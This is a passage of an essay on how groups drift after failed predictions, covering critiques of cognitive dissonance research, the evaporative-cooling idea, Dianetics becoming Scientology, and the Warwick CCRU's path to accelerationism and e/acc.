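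Defenders of cognitive dissonance say that the theory no longer depends on the evidence from Martin's group. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column on the site QOSHE, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out that the theory never predicted that a failure would always strengthen belief, or that the stronger belief would last. They cite thousands of experiments, including one from 1975 in which Christians read an article suggesting that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who thought the article was true then declared a stronger belief in his divinity.

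The experiments behind the theory have problems too. In 2024 a large group of laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion, here in favor of higher tuition fees. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they cannot tell themselves that the experimenter made them do it. The students' opinions did move toward their essays, but being given a choice made no difference. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even the students with little choice felt fairly free. The replication team answered its critics in *When Replication Fails* and added that much of the wider research relies on samples that are too small. The evidence for the theory is still stronger than the evidence for the book, but weaker than the theory's fame suggests.

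### Did other groups recruit harder?

If Festinger and his colleagues had found a general rule, other researchers should have seen it in other groups. Mostly they have not.

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden made the first attempt in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal church whose members had concluded from the prophecies of a "Mrs. Shepard" that nuclear war was about to begin. The members dug fallout shelters fifty miles from the nearest likely target. About 135 went in on 4 July, and Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins report in *When the Bombs Drop* (1983) that 103 stayed for all 42 days. When they came out, Mrs. Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" and they shouted that they did. They then reread the prophecies, decided that none had predicted an immediate attack, and concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world.

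They made no new effort to find converts, although reporters followed them throughout. Kelly counts the case as evidence against both parts of the theory, lasting conviction and recruiting. Melton's account supports him only on recruiting, since the members came out saying their faith was stronger.

Studies by Joseph Zygmunt in 1970 and Richard Singelenberg in 1989 similarly found that the Jehovah's Witnesses' recruiting suffered after their predicted dates passed. Like Mrs. Shepard's church, the Witnesses kept going.

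In the most detailed study, Balch and his colleagues followed a small breakaway Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, for more than fifteen years. Its founder, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted a nuclear war for 29 April 1980. Between then and 1995, he and his deputy, Neal Chase, set nineteen more dates for catastrophes, including a collision with Halley's comet and several nuclear bombings of New York. The researchers attended meetings, conducted forty-seven formal interviews with members and spent the night of the first prediction in the group's shelters.

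The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions in 1980, and its leader, Jensen, behaved as the theory predicts. He issued press releases and told his followers to teach as they never had before. He had brought a large box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped, and attendance fell sharply.

Melton's criticism of Festinger helps explain why so many such groups survive after a prediction fails. He argues that members hold the prediction as one belief among many, supported by friendships and weekly meetings, while outsiders see only the prediction. When it fails, members comfort each other first. On the morning after Christ failed to return in 1844, the Millerites who stayed in Hiram Edson's barn in Port Gibson, New York, prayed together and then went out to encourage other disappointed believers, not to look for converts.

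### What groups do after the date passes

The simplest response is to set another date. Jensen did so at once in 1980, and some Millerites moved the date to 1854. People who forecast the weather or the arrival of advanced AI also revise their predictions, so a new date alone is not a sign of drift. It suggests drift when people don't say what they got wrong or won't count another miss as evidence against their beliefs. Melton regards setting new dates as a common but temporary response, because fewer Millerites accepted each one.

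According to Melton, the most common and most lasting response is what he calls spiritualization, in which a group decides that the event did happen, but invisibly. Edson concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of a heavenly sanctuary on the appointed day in 1844, and this became Adventist doctrine. When the English prophet Joanna Southcott failed to give birth to a promised messiah in 1814, a follower explained that God had taken the child directly from the womb to heaven. Members of Universal Link, a network of mediums that expected a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967, later reported that cosmic energies had been pouring out all year.

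Melton points out that these believers had replaced a claim that could be proved wrong with one that could not. Groups that survive this way have therefore drifted by definition, even if they began as religious groups.

Blame is a less common response to failed predictions in these studies than its reputation suggests. Zygmunt listed it as one of three standard responses, in which believers say that some force inside or outside the group has upset the timetable. Spear's story of the mob that smashed his motor is an example. But Balch and his colleagues recorded seven kinds of explanation in Missoula, and none involved blaming an enemy. The leaders said they had miscalculated, that God had granted a reprieve or that the prediction was a test. When members blamed anyone, they blamed themselves for not being spiritually ready.

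The fourth response is to lose interest, which can happen even when the group survives. The Missoula believers built shelters in 1980. By 1986 they were hedging in advance, saying that the comet might be a distraction or that Jensen was only a man. In the 1990s they kept up their jobs and committee meetings and barely mentioned the dates. By 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still cared much about them. Jensen and Chase went on claiming to be right.

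Other groups end, and scholars disagree about how often. Melton wrote that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. In an influential 1999 review, Lorne Dawson warned against relying on a small group packed with covert researchers, but agreed that many groups survive. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this confidence comes from survivorship bias. A group that folds in a month leaves few records and nobody to interview, so scholars mostly study the groups that lasted. When Kelly checked five cases that Melton had counted as survivals, two had disintegrated at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody could establish what became of a fourth. He concludes that the most common outcome is that the group dies.

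Kelly is persuasive about the bias, but the saucer clubs of the 1950s often lasted only a few months, whether or not they had predicted anything. To show that failed predictions cause groups to break up, a researcher would have to compare groups whose predictions failed with similar groups that never set a date. Nobody has made that comparison, and until someone does, there are no trustworthy percentages for any of these responses.

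Kelly also finds that groups do better after a failed prophecy if it came from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than if it came from a leader's private revelations. This fits the cases above. The Millerites could decide that they had misread Scripture and go on reading it, but Martin's followers had no source other than Martin.

### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky (2007), whose essays founded the rationalist community, proposed another way a failed prophecy can make a group more extreme. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. These carry off more than their share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* applies this idea to a group after a shock, when the doubters leave first and the group's average conviction rises.

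Suppose that five members are 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100 percent certain, an average of 76. If the first two leave, the average rises to 90, although nobody has become more certain. Yudkowsky adds that once the moderates are gone, the remaining members hear only from each other and individually become more extreme.

He illustrated who leaves first with the member of Martin's group who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. He also used the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who split after her affair with her deputy Nathaniel Branden came to light, and a transhumanist mailing list that shifted to the political left after a few members drove out the libertarians with insults. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, pointed out that Russell Hardin had already described the mechanism under another name.

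Yudkowsky was explaining why cults "often come back stronger than before", but Kelly's work undermines that premise. People did leave Martin's house as the deadlines passed, which fits the theory, but those who stayed scattered within weeks instead of becoming more committed. Yudkowsky also cited the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had pointed to 1975, but Singelenberg's study found that the failed date hurt their recruiting.

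The Missoula sect fits his account less well. Attendance fell after 1980, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded, so the members who remained should have been the fervent ones. Yet the veterans of the 1980s took the later predictions less seriously than the newcomers did. They had seen earlier predictions fail, and they had jobs and children to think about. The people who left mostly cited quarrels over doctrine or personal conflicts, so they were not necessarily the moderates.

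The mechanism could still be real even if its most famous example does not hold up. When doubters leave a group, the average strength of belief among those who remain rises, and experiments have often found that like-minded people become more extreme after talking among themselves. The effect is strongest where members have little contact with outsiders, because neighbors and colleagues can raise the doubts that departed members used to raise. To test this, researchers would have to record how strongly each member believed before the shock and then note who left. Festinger's team collected something close to this, but the believers looked to the team's own researchers, among others, for reassurance.

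## How Dianetics became Scientology, 1950 to 1954

In 1950 L. Ron Hubbard, an American writer of science fiction and adventure stories, offered the public a therapy called Dianetics, which he promised would free people of neuroses and psychosomatic illnesses after as little as twenty hours. His customers found out one at a time that it had not done so, whereas Dorothy Martin's followers all learned on the same morning that her flood had not come. By 1954 Hubbard led a church that taught that human beings are immortal spirits with past lives, some of them on other planets.

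*The Creation of "Religious" Scientology* (Kent, 1999) quotes the opening pages of Hubbard's book, which promised scientific truths "independent of mysticism or metaphysics". Dianetics is a much clearer example of drift than the cases of Spear and Martin, because Hubbard began with claims that any doctor or psychologist could test, while they began with messages from spirits and extraterrestrials.

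### An exact science of the mind

Hubbard divided the mind into two main parts. The analytical mind works like a perfect computer but switches off in moments of pain, shock or unconsciousness. A cruder "reactive mind" then takes over and records everything, including any words spoken nearby. Hubbard called such a recording an engram and believed a similar scene could set it off years later. In one of his examples, a dog knocks down and bites a two-year-old girl while a car passes. As an adult she gets headaches when dogs bark or when a car makes the same sound, and doesn't know why.

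The treatment, called auditing, aimed to erase engrams. The patient, or "pre-clear", lay on a couch with closed eyes while an "auditor" sent them back to a painful incident and had them describe it repeatedly until the emotion had gone. The auditor then looked for an earlier incident, aiming eventually to reach the earliest engram, which Hubbard usually placed shortly after conception. He thought attempted abortions were a common cause of engrams. Wallis (1976), in *Poor Man's Psychoanalysis?*, cites a case from Hubbard's book that involved eighty-one attempted abortions, which even Hubbard called "an incredible number".

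A person with no engrams left was called a "clear", like a calculating machine with no keys stuck down. Clears would have perfect recall and a much higher IQ, and would not catch colds.

Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud had used the basic idea in the 1890s, when they treated hysteria by having patients relive traumatic events. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, said in a 1949 letter that Hubbard's approach drew on Freud's early work. Campbell was enthusiastic because Hubbard's sessions had relieved his chronic sinusitis. He recruited Joseph Winter, a general practitioner from Michigan, who submitted papers on Dianetics to two medical journals. Both rejected them, and Hubbard decided to write for the public instead. In a letter reproduced in Russell Miller's biography *Bare-Faced Messiah*, Hubbard told Winter that Dianetics "is a science and it does produce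 exact results uniformly".

### The boom and the missing clears

Campbell published Hubbard's long article in the May 1950 issue. The book, *Dianetics: The Modern Science of Mental Health*, followed on 9 May and became a best-seller. The Hubbard Dianetic Research Foundation opened in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and charged $500 for a four-week auditors' course, but most readers practiced on their families and friends.

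Helen O'Brien, an early Dianeticist, recalls in her memoir *Dianetics in Limbo* that thousands of Dianetics clubs sprang up. She quotes a professor who wrote in the *New York Times* that "history has become a race between Dianetics and catastrophe". Hubbard expected the people who went clear to form "an aristocracy of the mind" that would guide everyone else. The movement was only loosely millenarian because, despite his grand hopes for society, he set no date and expected the change to spread person by person.

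The fullest study of these years is Roy Wallis's *The Road to Total Freedom* (1976). Wallis, a British sociologist, interviewed eighty-three people, many of them former members. He also showed the manuscript to the Church of Scientology, changed some of the wording after long negotiations, and printed a hostile reply that the church had commissioned.

Wallis found that early followers were mostly middle-class and well educated, and that many read science fiction. Menadue (2018), in *Hubbard Bubble, Dianetics Trouble*, argues that the "clear" made sense to science fiction readers, who were used to heroes with enhanced powers. More than half of the thirty-one early members Wallis asked had already tried Theosophy, Rosicrucianism, hypnosis or something similar. They came from the cultic milieu, and some already knew about reincarnation.

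Hubbard said he had produced about two hundred clears before the book came out. In 1950 he presented one of them, Sonya Bianca, to a large audience in Los Angeles. She was supposed to remember everything she had ever seen or heard, but according to Wallis she failed simple memory tests. The others never came forward. Many people who had tried the technique at home gave up after finding little or no improvement. The Elizabeth foundation's income fell by about a quarter between January and February 1951.

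### How the sessions reached past lives

Patients who did not go clear should have counted against the theory, but auditors could always say they had not yet reached the earliest engram. *Crisis and Transition*, a chapter of Wallis's book, traces how this reasoning led to earlier and earlier memories. When reliving conception did not clear people, they produced memories of being a sperm or an egg. When that did not work either, some began to remember dying in earlier lives.

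Pre-clears found such memories because auditors asked for them. Hubbard advised auditors to demand that the pre-clear go straight to conception, and added that "the pre-clear will normally do so". In a recording of one public demonstration, a woman tells him that she is imagining being a baby. He asks what she can see, who comes into the room and what her mother is saying. When she cannot understand the words, he asks whether they are in a different language, and she agrees. He presses her for the first word, and she laughs and says, "Maboushsa."

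She had said at the start that she was imagining things, but nothing in the procedure separated imagination from memory. Psychologists already knew of the problem. In a 1940 experiment, Paul Campbell Young told hypnotized adults to return to their third birthday and asked others to pretend to be three. On tests, the pretenders performed more like real three-year-olds than the hypnotized adults did. He concluded that the hypnotized adults had probably been playing a role without knowing it.

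Feeling better after recalling a memory does not show that the memory is true, either. The psychiatrist William Sargant reported that soldiers with war neuroses recovered just as well when doctors drugged them and led them through frightening scenes that had never happened.

A technique that treats whatever comes up in a session as data will confirm past lives as readily as childhood memories. The introspective sessions at Leverage Research in the 2010s had the same weakness. A patient who remembers a childhood accident can ask a parent about it, but has no way to check a memory of dying in another galaxy. In lectures late in 1950, Hubbard told students that "agreement and reality are synonymous", which made such memories even harder to question.

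Hubbard wrote that the foundation's board tried to ban the subject of past lives in July 1950, and that people begged him to leave it out of print in case the public connected Dianetics with spiritualism. Some former students said the foundation had expelled the first person who reported reliving a past life, though Wallis could not confirm this. Hubbard seems to have hesitated briefly before he took up the idea.

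Winter resigned that October. He disliked the research into previous deaths. He also suspected that much of the therapy's effect was suggestion, doubted that anyone could become clear, and thought poorly trained auditors might do harm. He had expected the foundation to carry out scientific research, and it had not. Winter set up a private practice in Manhattan, where he gradually stopped using Dianetics.

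*Bare-Faced Messiah* quotes another explanation Hubbard gave for his break with Winter and Campbell. He said he had refused to let them write about Dianetics because they knew too little and their "aberrations" were "too broad". Since he taught that engrams cause aberrations, he could now use his theory to explain why people criticized it. He answered hostile psychiatrists in the same way.

### What the controlled tests found

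Hubbard claimed to have recovered long conversations that doctors and nurses had held over deeply anesthetized patients. *An Experimental Investigation of Hubbard's Engram Hypothesis* (Fox, Davis and Lebovit, 1959) tested this claim with the help of the Dianetic foundation in Los Angeles. The foundation supplied the auditors and the subject, an employee it considered well suited to the task.

A doctor injected the man with sodium pentothal until he was unconscious. One of the researchers then read him thirty-five words from a physics textbook. During the last eighteen words, the researcher squeezed the tissue between the man's fingers, because the foundation had suggested that pain would fix the engram. Each side recorded the reading, and a colleague kept both recordings.

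Auditing began two days later. After thirty-one hours, the auditors sent in phrases such as "Number one is the result of prime plus three." None was related to the passage. The subject had had many chances to see the researcher carrying a physics book, which probably explains the equations. The auditors also reported that he heard sounds vividly when he returned to the womb but heard nothing from the one event that had been recorded. After almost six months they had not recovered the passage. A single subject cannot rule out every exception, but the foundation had chosen him, and Hubbard had claimed that everyone had the mechanism he described.

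Harvey Jay Fischer tested Dianetic therapy for a doctorate at New York University in 1953. He divided thirty-six applicants at a Dianetic center into three matched groups. Over about two months, one group received thirty-six hours of auditing, another eighteen, and the third none. According to his dissertation, he encouraged the applicants to do their best by telling them that the center would use the results.

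Fischer measured intelligence, mathematical ability and personality conflicts before and after auditing, and found no systematic effect on any of them. In *The Experiment* he limits this finding to people like his subjects and to the tests he used. With so few people he could have missed a small benefit, but Hubbard had claimed a large one, writing that IQ "soars". The foundation published test results that showed gains, but it had no untreated group for comparison, and people usually score higher the second time they take an intelligence test.

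### From Wichita to the thetan

The foundation was also running out of money. One director later wrote that the combined income of its branches in November 1950 covered just under a tenth of the payroll. In January 1951 New Jersey's medical examiners took action against it for teaching medicine without a license. They later dropped the case, but the publicity led creditors to demand payment.

Don Purcell, a businessman and keen Dianeticist from Wichita, Kansas, offered money and a building, and the foundation moved there that spring. A court then held the Wichita organization responsible for the old debts. Purcell tried to keep spending within income, while Hubbard kept introducing new techniques and insisted on pursuing past lives despite Purcell's objections.

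In February 1952 Hubbard resigned and sold his shares. Purcell put the foundation into bankruptcy and bought its assets, including the copyright in Hubbard's book, at auction for $6,124. Purcell's side accused one of Hubbard's associates of removing mailing lists and tapes. Scientology officials told Wallis that Purcell had allowed it and then gone back on his word.

Hubbard had lost the rights to Dianetics, so he moved to Phoenix, Arizona, and launched Scientology. Miller, in *Bare-Faced Messiah*, calls it "a development of undeniable expedience", because it kept Hubbard in business whatever the courts decided. With Winter and Purcell gone, he no longer had colleagues who could stop him from teaching about past lives. Yudkowsky's idea of evaporative cooling fits these departures from the leadership better than it fits Martin's group.

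In March 1952 Hubbard introduced the E-meter, which passes a small electric current through tin cans in the pre-clear's hands and shows changes in the current on a dial. Soon afterward he announced that he had discovered the human soul, which he called the thetan. He taught that thetans had once created universes almost as a game but had since become trapped in matter, energy, space and time, and that Scientology would free them. That June he audited a follower named Volney Mathison, who came away believing he had helped invent a weapon forty-two trillion years earlier in the "T-8 Galaxy".

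Outsiders can read the E-meter's dial as well as Scientologists can, but a needle that moves when someone mentions a galactic war shows at most that the person reacted. The auditor has to supply the connection to a past life.

Hubbard later looked for even earlier causes. In secret courses of the 1960s he taught that a galactic ruler named Xenu had brought billions of people to Earth seventy-five million years ago and killed them, and that their spirits still cling to the living. Kent points out that, for Scientologists, this explains why a person who has gone clear can still have problems.

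### Why it became a church

According to Kent, Hubbard became involved in founding churches three and a half years after his book appeared, which would be late 1953. A Church of Scientology followed in California in 1954.

Hubbard traced Scientology's spiritual side to long before Dianetics. According to the *Church of Scientology Timeline*, he said that he had nearly died under anesthetic in 1938, glimpsed the "secret of life" and rushed to record it in a manuscript called "Excalibur". By this account he had always been looking for the soul, and Dianetics, which dealt only with the body, was a stage in that search. He also presented the soul as a scientific finding, writing in 1951 that the evidence for it was "of a highly scientific nature".

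*The Lee Report* (Lee, 1970) quotes the movement's description of itself as a "spiritual guide" to "Total Freedom". The movement seeks to free souls, teaches how the universe began and allows for a Supreme Being, so it fits most people's idea of a religion, whatever its founder's motives.

Kent thinks those motives were largely practical. A religious label could bring protection from medical regulators and relief from taxes, and Hubbard had just had trouble with both doctors and creditors. Kent also notes that Hubbard could have gone on discussing past lives as a supposed science, without a church. The 1938 story is hard to reconcile with a book that rejected mysticism.

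Expedience explains the founding of the churches better than it explains the belief in past lives. People reported past lives in sessions in the summer of 1950, when the book was selling well and the directors thought the subject would damage the foundation. Hubbard may have had a financial motive for adopting the idea two years later, but it first came from people who were following his instructions.

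### One source of truth

Wallis explains the change mainly through the struggle for control. He uses "cult" to mean a loose group whose members see it as one of many paths to the truth and decide for themselves what to believe. Such groups tend to break up, because members mix in ideas from elsewhere, local teachers act independently and few people feel obliged to stay. A leader who wants to hold the group together can claim that the truth comes only through him. If followers accept this, he can define heresy and expel people for it, and the cult becomes what Wallis calls a sect.

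The Dianetics of 1951 and 1952 fits this description well. Former followers offered E-Therapy and Synergetics, and one sold a book called *Dianetics Perfected*. Another group took up alchemy to make gold. The most serious rival was Ronald Howes of Minneapolis, whose circle declared him clear in January 1952. He told admirers that he might live another four hundred years if his anti-gravity plan worked, and that he was trying to regrow his teeth but so far had only sore gums. Many Dianeticists traveled to see him, until the press reported a police investigation and his claim to a doctorate proved false.

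Howes was a threat because Hubbard had told everyone that they could audit and go clear. Like the mediums of Spear's day, any Dianeticist could make discoveries, and there was no agreed way to tell whose were right. Hubbard responded with rules. He had already labeled unapproved methods "Black Dianetics". In 1954 his association told amateur groups that only its members could use Scientology's teachings, and it revoked the certificates of auditors who went their own way. Its journal recommended suing unauthorized groups "to harass and discourage rather than to win". The pressure fell mainly on auditors, who could lose their right to practice. The record from this period does not show the control over ordinary members' lives that defines a high-demand group.

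Wallis's theory explains why Hubbard wanted control better than it explains why people gave it to him. Some followers hardly noticed the change from Dianetics to Scientology. One American who went to Phoenix to study Dianetics found it was "already Scientology" and could not see much difference. Wallis compares Hubbard with Mary Baker Eddy, the founder of Christian Science, and the couple who founded the Unity movement, who also centralized their authority. All of these leaders succeeded, so the comparison cannot show how often such a claim to sole authority drives followers away. Spiritualism, which had many leaders and no official creed, outlived most of its local societies.

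Purcell's foundation did not last. By 1954 it had only 112 active members, and Purcell, who now preferred Synergetics, gave the Dianetics copyrights back to Hubbard. Many of the early members who disliked Hubbard's growing authority moved on to other teachers. One early member in England told Wallis that they had "reached the end with Krishnamurti", who had refused the role of messiah that Annie Besant wanted for him.

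## From the Warwick cyberculture group to accelerationism

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) was a circle of philosophers and graduate students at the University of Warwick in England. Its members came to argue that the difference between fact and fiction hardly mattered, whereas Hubbard had always presented his discoveries as facts. In the late 1990s they moved from studying networks and runaway markets to numerology and demons of their own invention. Some of their ideas about technology later reached Silicon Valley, mostly without the occult material.

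### Runaway feedback and the year 2012

The two leading figures were Sadie Plant, who wrote about women and digital technology, and Nick Land, a lecturer in philosophy. In 1992 they presented "Cyberpositive", an essay that borrowed from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating off because the room is too warm. In positive feedback, each change causes more of the same, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

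Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, valued stabilizing feedback, but Sadie Plant and Nick Land preferred runaway feedback. According to *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009), the full version of a report the music journalist Simon Reynolds wrote in 1999, they welcomed the way markets create disorder and break down control. They had lost patience with a political left that only wanted to slow capitalism down.

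Land added to that position a claim that is harder to dispute on economic grounds. He described capitalism as "an invasion from the future", in which an artificial intelligence that does not exist yet arranges the conditions for its own construction. His essay "Meltdown" also gave a timetable. A blog post, Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*, quotes its thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps add up to one more year, so history passes infinitely many thresholds before 2012. Mackay and Brassier (2011) give the same end date in the *Editors' Introduction* to Land's collected writings.

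The arithmetic is correct, but it measures nothing, because the first year and the first gap determine the last year. If Land had started with Luther's protest in 1517, the same halving would have put the meltdown in 2029. Still, anyone could check this millenarian prediction against a calendar. Land seems to have lost interest in it early. By 2010 he lived in Shanghai, and he wrote in a guide to the city's World Expo that modernity "continuously complicates anticipations of an end time".

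### The office above the Body Shop

Warwick recruited Plant as a research fellow in 1995, and she brought several of her students from Birmingham. The university expected something like internet studies, but the result was reading groups that mixed philosophy with neurology and science fiction and, in 1996, a conference that alternated talks with DJ sets. Times Higher Education's *Cyber seers* quotes a description of the new "tribe" at Warwick as "Nick Land, Sadie Plant and 70 per cent of the graduate school".

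Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork for the CCRU. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that officially the group had never existed, although its name was on a door fifty meters from his own. Land ran it for a final year and then gave up his lectureship, because the department did not count the group's publications as philosophy. The members moved to an office above a Body Shop in Leamington Spa, the birthplace of the occultist Aleister Crowley.

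Mark Fisher, a member who later became a well-known cultural critic, complained to Reynolds that a university never lets researchers follow an idea wherever it leads, "because who would mark it?" His complaint had some basis, since one member of the department had objected to a student's thesis by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism. But examiners also ask researchers how they know their claims are true, and the group no longer had examiners.

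The group had also lost Plant. She told Reynolds that she could not really go along with the "numerical mysticism", partly because she disliked finding herself "the sensible, conservative one". Joseph Winter had a similar role in Dianetics before he resigned.

The CCRU was small and intense, but the record does not support calling it a high-demand group. Members went on teaching and finishing their doctorates, and nobody reports that the group took their money or punished them for leaving. Land did have charismatic authority. The writer Kodwo Eshun, an associate of the group, said Land "wants acolytes", and Land later said that "utter submission to The Entity", meaning the group as a collective being, had been key. The cultural historian Judith Williamson, who had clashed with members in public, found it "spooky" that they all "spoke as one".

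### Numbers and demons

The new office had strange charts on its walls. One combined the Tree of Life, a diagram from the Jewish mystical tradition of Kabbalah, with the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. Another matched the vertebrae of the human spine to phases of prehistory. Land told Reynolds that the group was giving up "the fuzziness of discursive articulation", meaning ordinary philosophical prose, for diagrams of numbers, which he thought were more rigorous.

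The members used digital reduction, which adds up the digits of a number until only one is left (1996 gives 25, which gives 7). They also used triangular numbers, the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. Their diagrams included the Numogram, which the art magazine Spike calls the group's calling card. It has ten zones, numbered 0 to 9, and links pairs that add up to nine, such as 4 and 5. The group assigned a named demon to each of the forty-five possible pairs of zones.

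Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify matching pairs of digits with demons. Every whole number reduces to a single digit, so every date belongs to some zone, as does every word once its letters have numerical values. A numerologist using this method therefore always finds something, as does a Dianetic auditor who asks for an earlier memory.

The group attributed its main discoveries to a "Professor Barker", a character based on one in a book by the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. When Reynolds called Barker imaginary, Land, with what Reynolds saw as a mischievous glint in his eye, replied that the group would now be "a bit reluctant" to use that word, since they had learned more from Barker than from real teachers.

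Barker's main theory was that the Earth suffered a trauma when its surface cooled and sealed a core of burning iron inside, and that this trauma has marked everything formed since. Mackay and Brassier mention the claim that lower back pain is an expression of this trauma. Anna Greenspan, a member of the group, told Reynolds that blood also contains iron, and that the goal was to "hook up" with the planet's core.

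Both places do contain iron. The group despised metaphor and insisted that it was describing matter, though the trauma sounds like a metaphor from Freud. Williamson accused the members of using physical processes as metaphors while denying it. Spear's circle had done the same with its electrical "brain" and "lungs".

An allied art collective, Orphan Drift, went further. William Gibson's novel *Count Zero*, in which spirits like those of Haitian voodoo appear in cyberspace, inspired the artists to take voodoo rites seriously and keep cages of snakes at their London headquarters. Reynolds thought they believed humanity would soon abandon the body and become pure spirit.

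### Hyperstition

The group called its method hyperstition, a play on "superstition" that means a fiction that makes itself real. Part of the idea is sound. If enough depositors believe a false rumor that their bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Gibson's *Neuromancer* popularized the word "cyberspace" in 1984, and people who loved the novel later built some of what it had led them to imagine. Investors fund a technology because of the hype, and their funding can make the hype come true.

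The CCRU went much further. In a passage that Philosophy for Life quotes, the group described universes, religions and hoaxes alike as "practical fiction" and "ultimately unworthy of belief". On this view, one asks what a story produces rather than whether it is true.

This removes the distinction between modelling something and believing in it. We judge a model against something that does not depend on it. If a forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was wrong. But a hyperstition works partly through its believers, so a failure may simply mean that too few people joined in. A doubter then looks like an obstacle instead of someone checking the result. Practitioners can also sincerely say that they believe nothing and still behave as believers would.

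Crowley had made a similar move. An essay from Urbanomic, Mackay's publishing house, opens with Crowley's remark that it is "immaterial" whether spirits exist, because "by doing certain things, certain results follow". Somebody could at least test that claim by counting how often the results follow, but nobody in Reynolds's report did.

Hyperstition also works only where the outcome depends on what people believe. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a story about AI can attract the money to build it. But a story cannot traumatize the Earth's core or make history end in 2012.

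### Experiment, joke or breakdown?

The people who were there disagree about what the group was doing. Reynolds concluded that the members "sincerely believe" their spiral diagram held something close to the secret of the universe. Fisher reposted Reynolds's article on his own blog, as *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)*, and introduced it as "a document of a moment in time". Eshun preferred to call the group "concept-engineers", who set aside whether a theory is true and use the parts that work.

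Much of the writing was plainly fiction. In one text quoted by Philosophy for Life, a narrator reports that the CCRU held nightly rituals for demons, learned to count from a sea-beast and had probably taken part in human sacrifice "on a massive scale". According to Matthes & Seitz Berlin's *Okkultes Denken*, Land himself started most of the wild rumors about him, such as that he had risen from the dead or was an android from the future. A former doctoral student, writing in Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), remembers him as brilliant but "remarkably immature".

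But irony does not explain everything. Mackay, a former student of Land's, wrote in a passage reproduced in FoAM's *nick land* that Land's experiment "went beyond writing" in a search for channels to the "outside". Mackay and Brassier describe a hope that numbers, voodoo and dance music might give access to the forces at work inside capitalism, which implies that these practices were expected to have an effect.

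Several members reportedly had breakdowns amid heavy amphetamine use. Mackay, a former student, wrote that Land "did 'go mad'" in any normal sense of the word, and then documented the process as if writing up a failed experiment. This description is not a diagnosis, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was all an elaborate joke.

Mackay and Brassier concluded that the attempt "experimentally failed", though it was only loosely an experiment. Their admission is more convincing because they were introducing a book they wanted people to read. Fisher later wrote, as quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013), that "Land was our Nietzsche", and promised to point out "serious problems" with Land's theories. Former members seem to have valued the writing and the excitement far more than the numbers.

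### What accelerationism kept

Accelerationism kept the group's view of markets and technology and mostly dropped the numerology. Beckett (2017), in the *Guardian* article *Accelerationism*, defines accelerationists as people who want technology and capitalism "massively sped up and intensified", either because this is best for humanity or because there is no alternative. The word came from the critic Benjamin Noys. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Kritik Bakış's repost of a February 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Land, dates it to 2008.

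People with incompatible aims then adopted accelerationism. Left accelerationists, including Fisher, hoped that automation would carry society beyond capitalism. Neo-Nazis use the word for terrorism meant to start a race war, and they draw more on the neo-Nazi writer James Mason than on Land. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) reports that the left version has faded and that the violent right and Silicon Valley now keep the word in use.

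Land moved to the right. After his recovery he joined the American blogger Curtis Yarvin in attacking democracy and argued that states should be run like companies. Philosophy for Life also accuses him of taking up "human biodiversity", a modern name for scientific racism. These are political positions that a reader can reject without any secret knowledge.

One feature of the earlier thinking did survive. Mackay and Brassier say that Land ended up with an "empirically unfalsifiable commitment" to capitalism's endless capacity to innovate. No result can count against this belief for someone who has decided in advance that whatever capitalism produces is progress.

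d'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that in 2025 the occult researcher Conrad Flynn told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that people are using AI to build the demons of the Book of Revelation, and that this is "Nick Land's position". Land's texts of the 1990s do feature an Antichrist who is a swarm of infiltrators from the future, but Flynn presented this figure as a plan for something to build.

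Land's admirers can offer a milder reading. BLIIS's *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism* treats his demons as "machinic or libidinal agencies", or as ideas that spread like infections. A sociologist could study how ideas spread without anyone directing them, so this reading involves no drift toward esoteric belief. But it gives no reason to use the Numogram, because adding the digits of a date will not help anyone find a demon that is only a pattern of behavior. Land has not abandoned numerology either, since he turned to religious and numerological themes in October 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Nick Land*.

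Land's sharpest recent critic is the philosopher Reza Negarestani, whose essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" argues for revising what it means to be human. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he attacked Land's following for a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". Hyperstition allows this kind of immunity whether or not anyone believes in the demons.

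### The thermodynamic god

In 2022 two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name mocks effective altruism. Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI chip company. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted the label. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, notes that Andreessen, an adviser to the White House, lists Land as a "patron saint". His list also includes Adam Smith and Richard Feynman, so it shows Land's influence and not a shared belief in demons.

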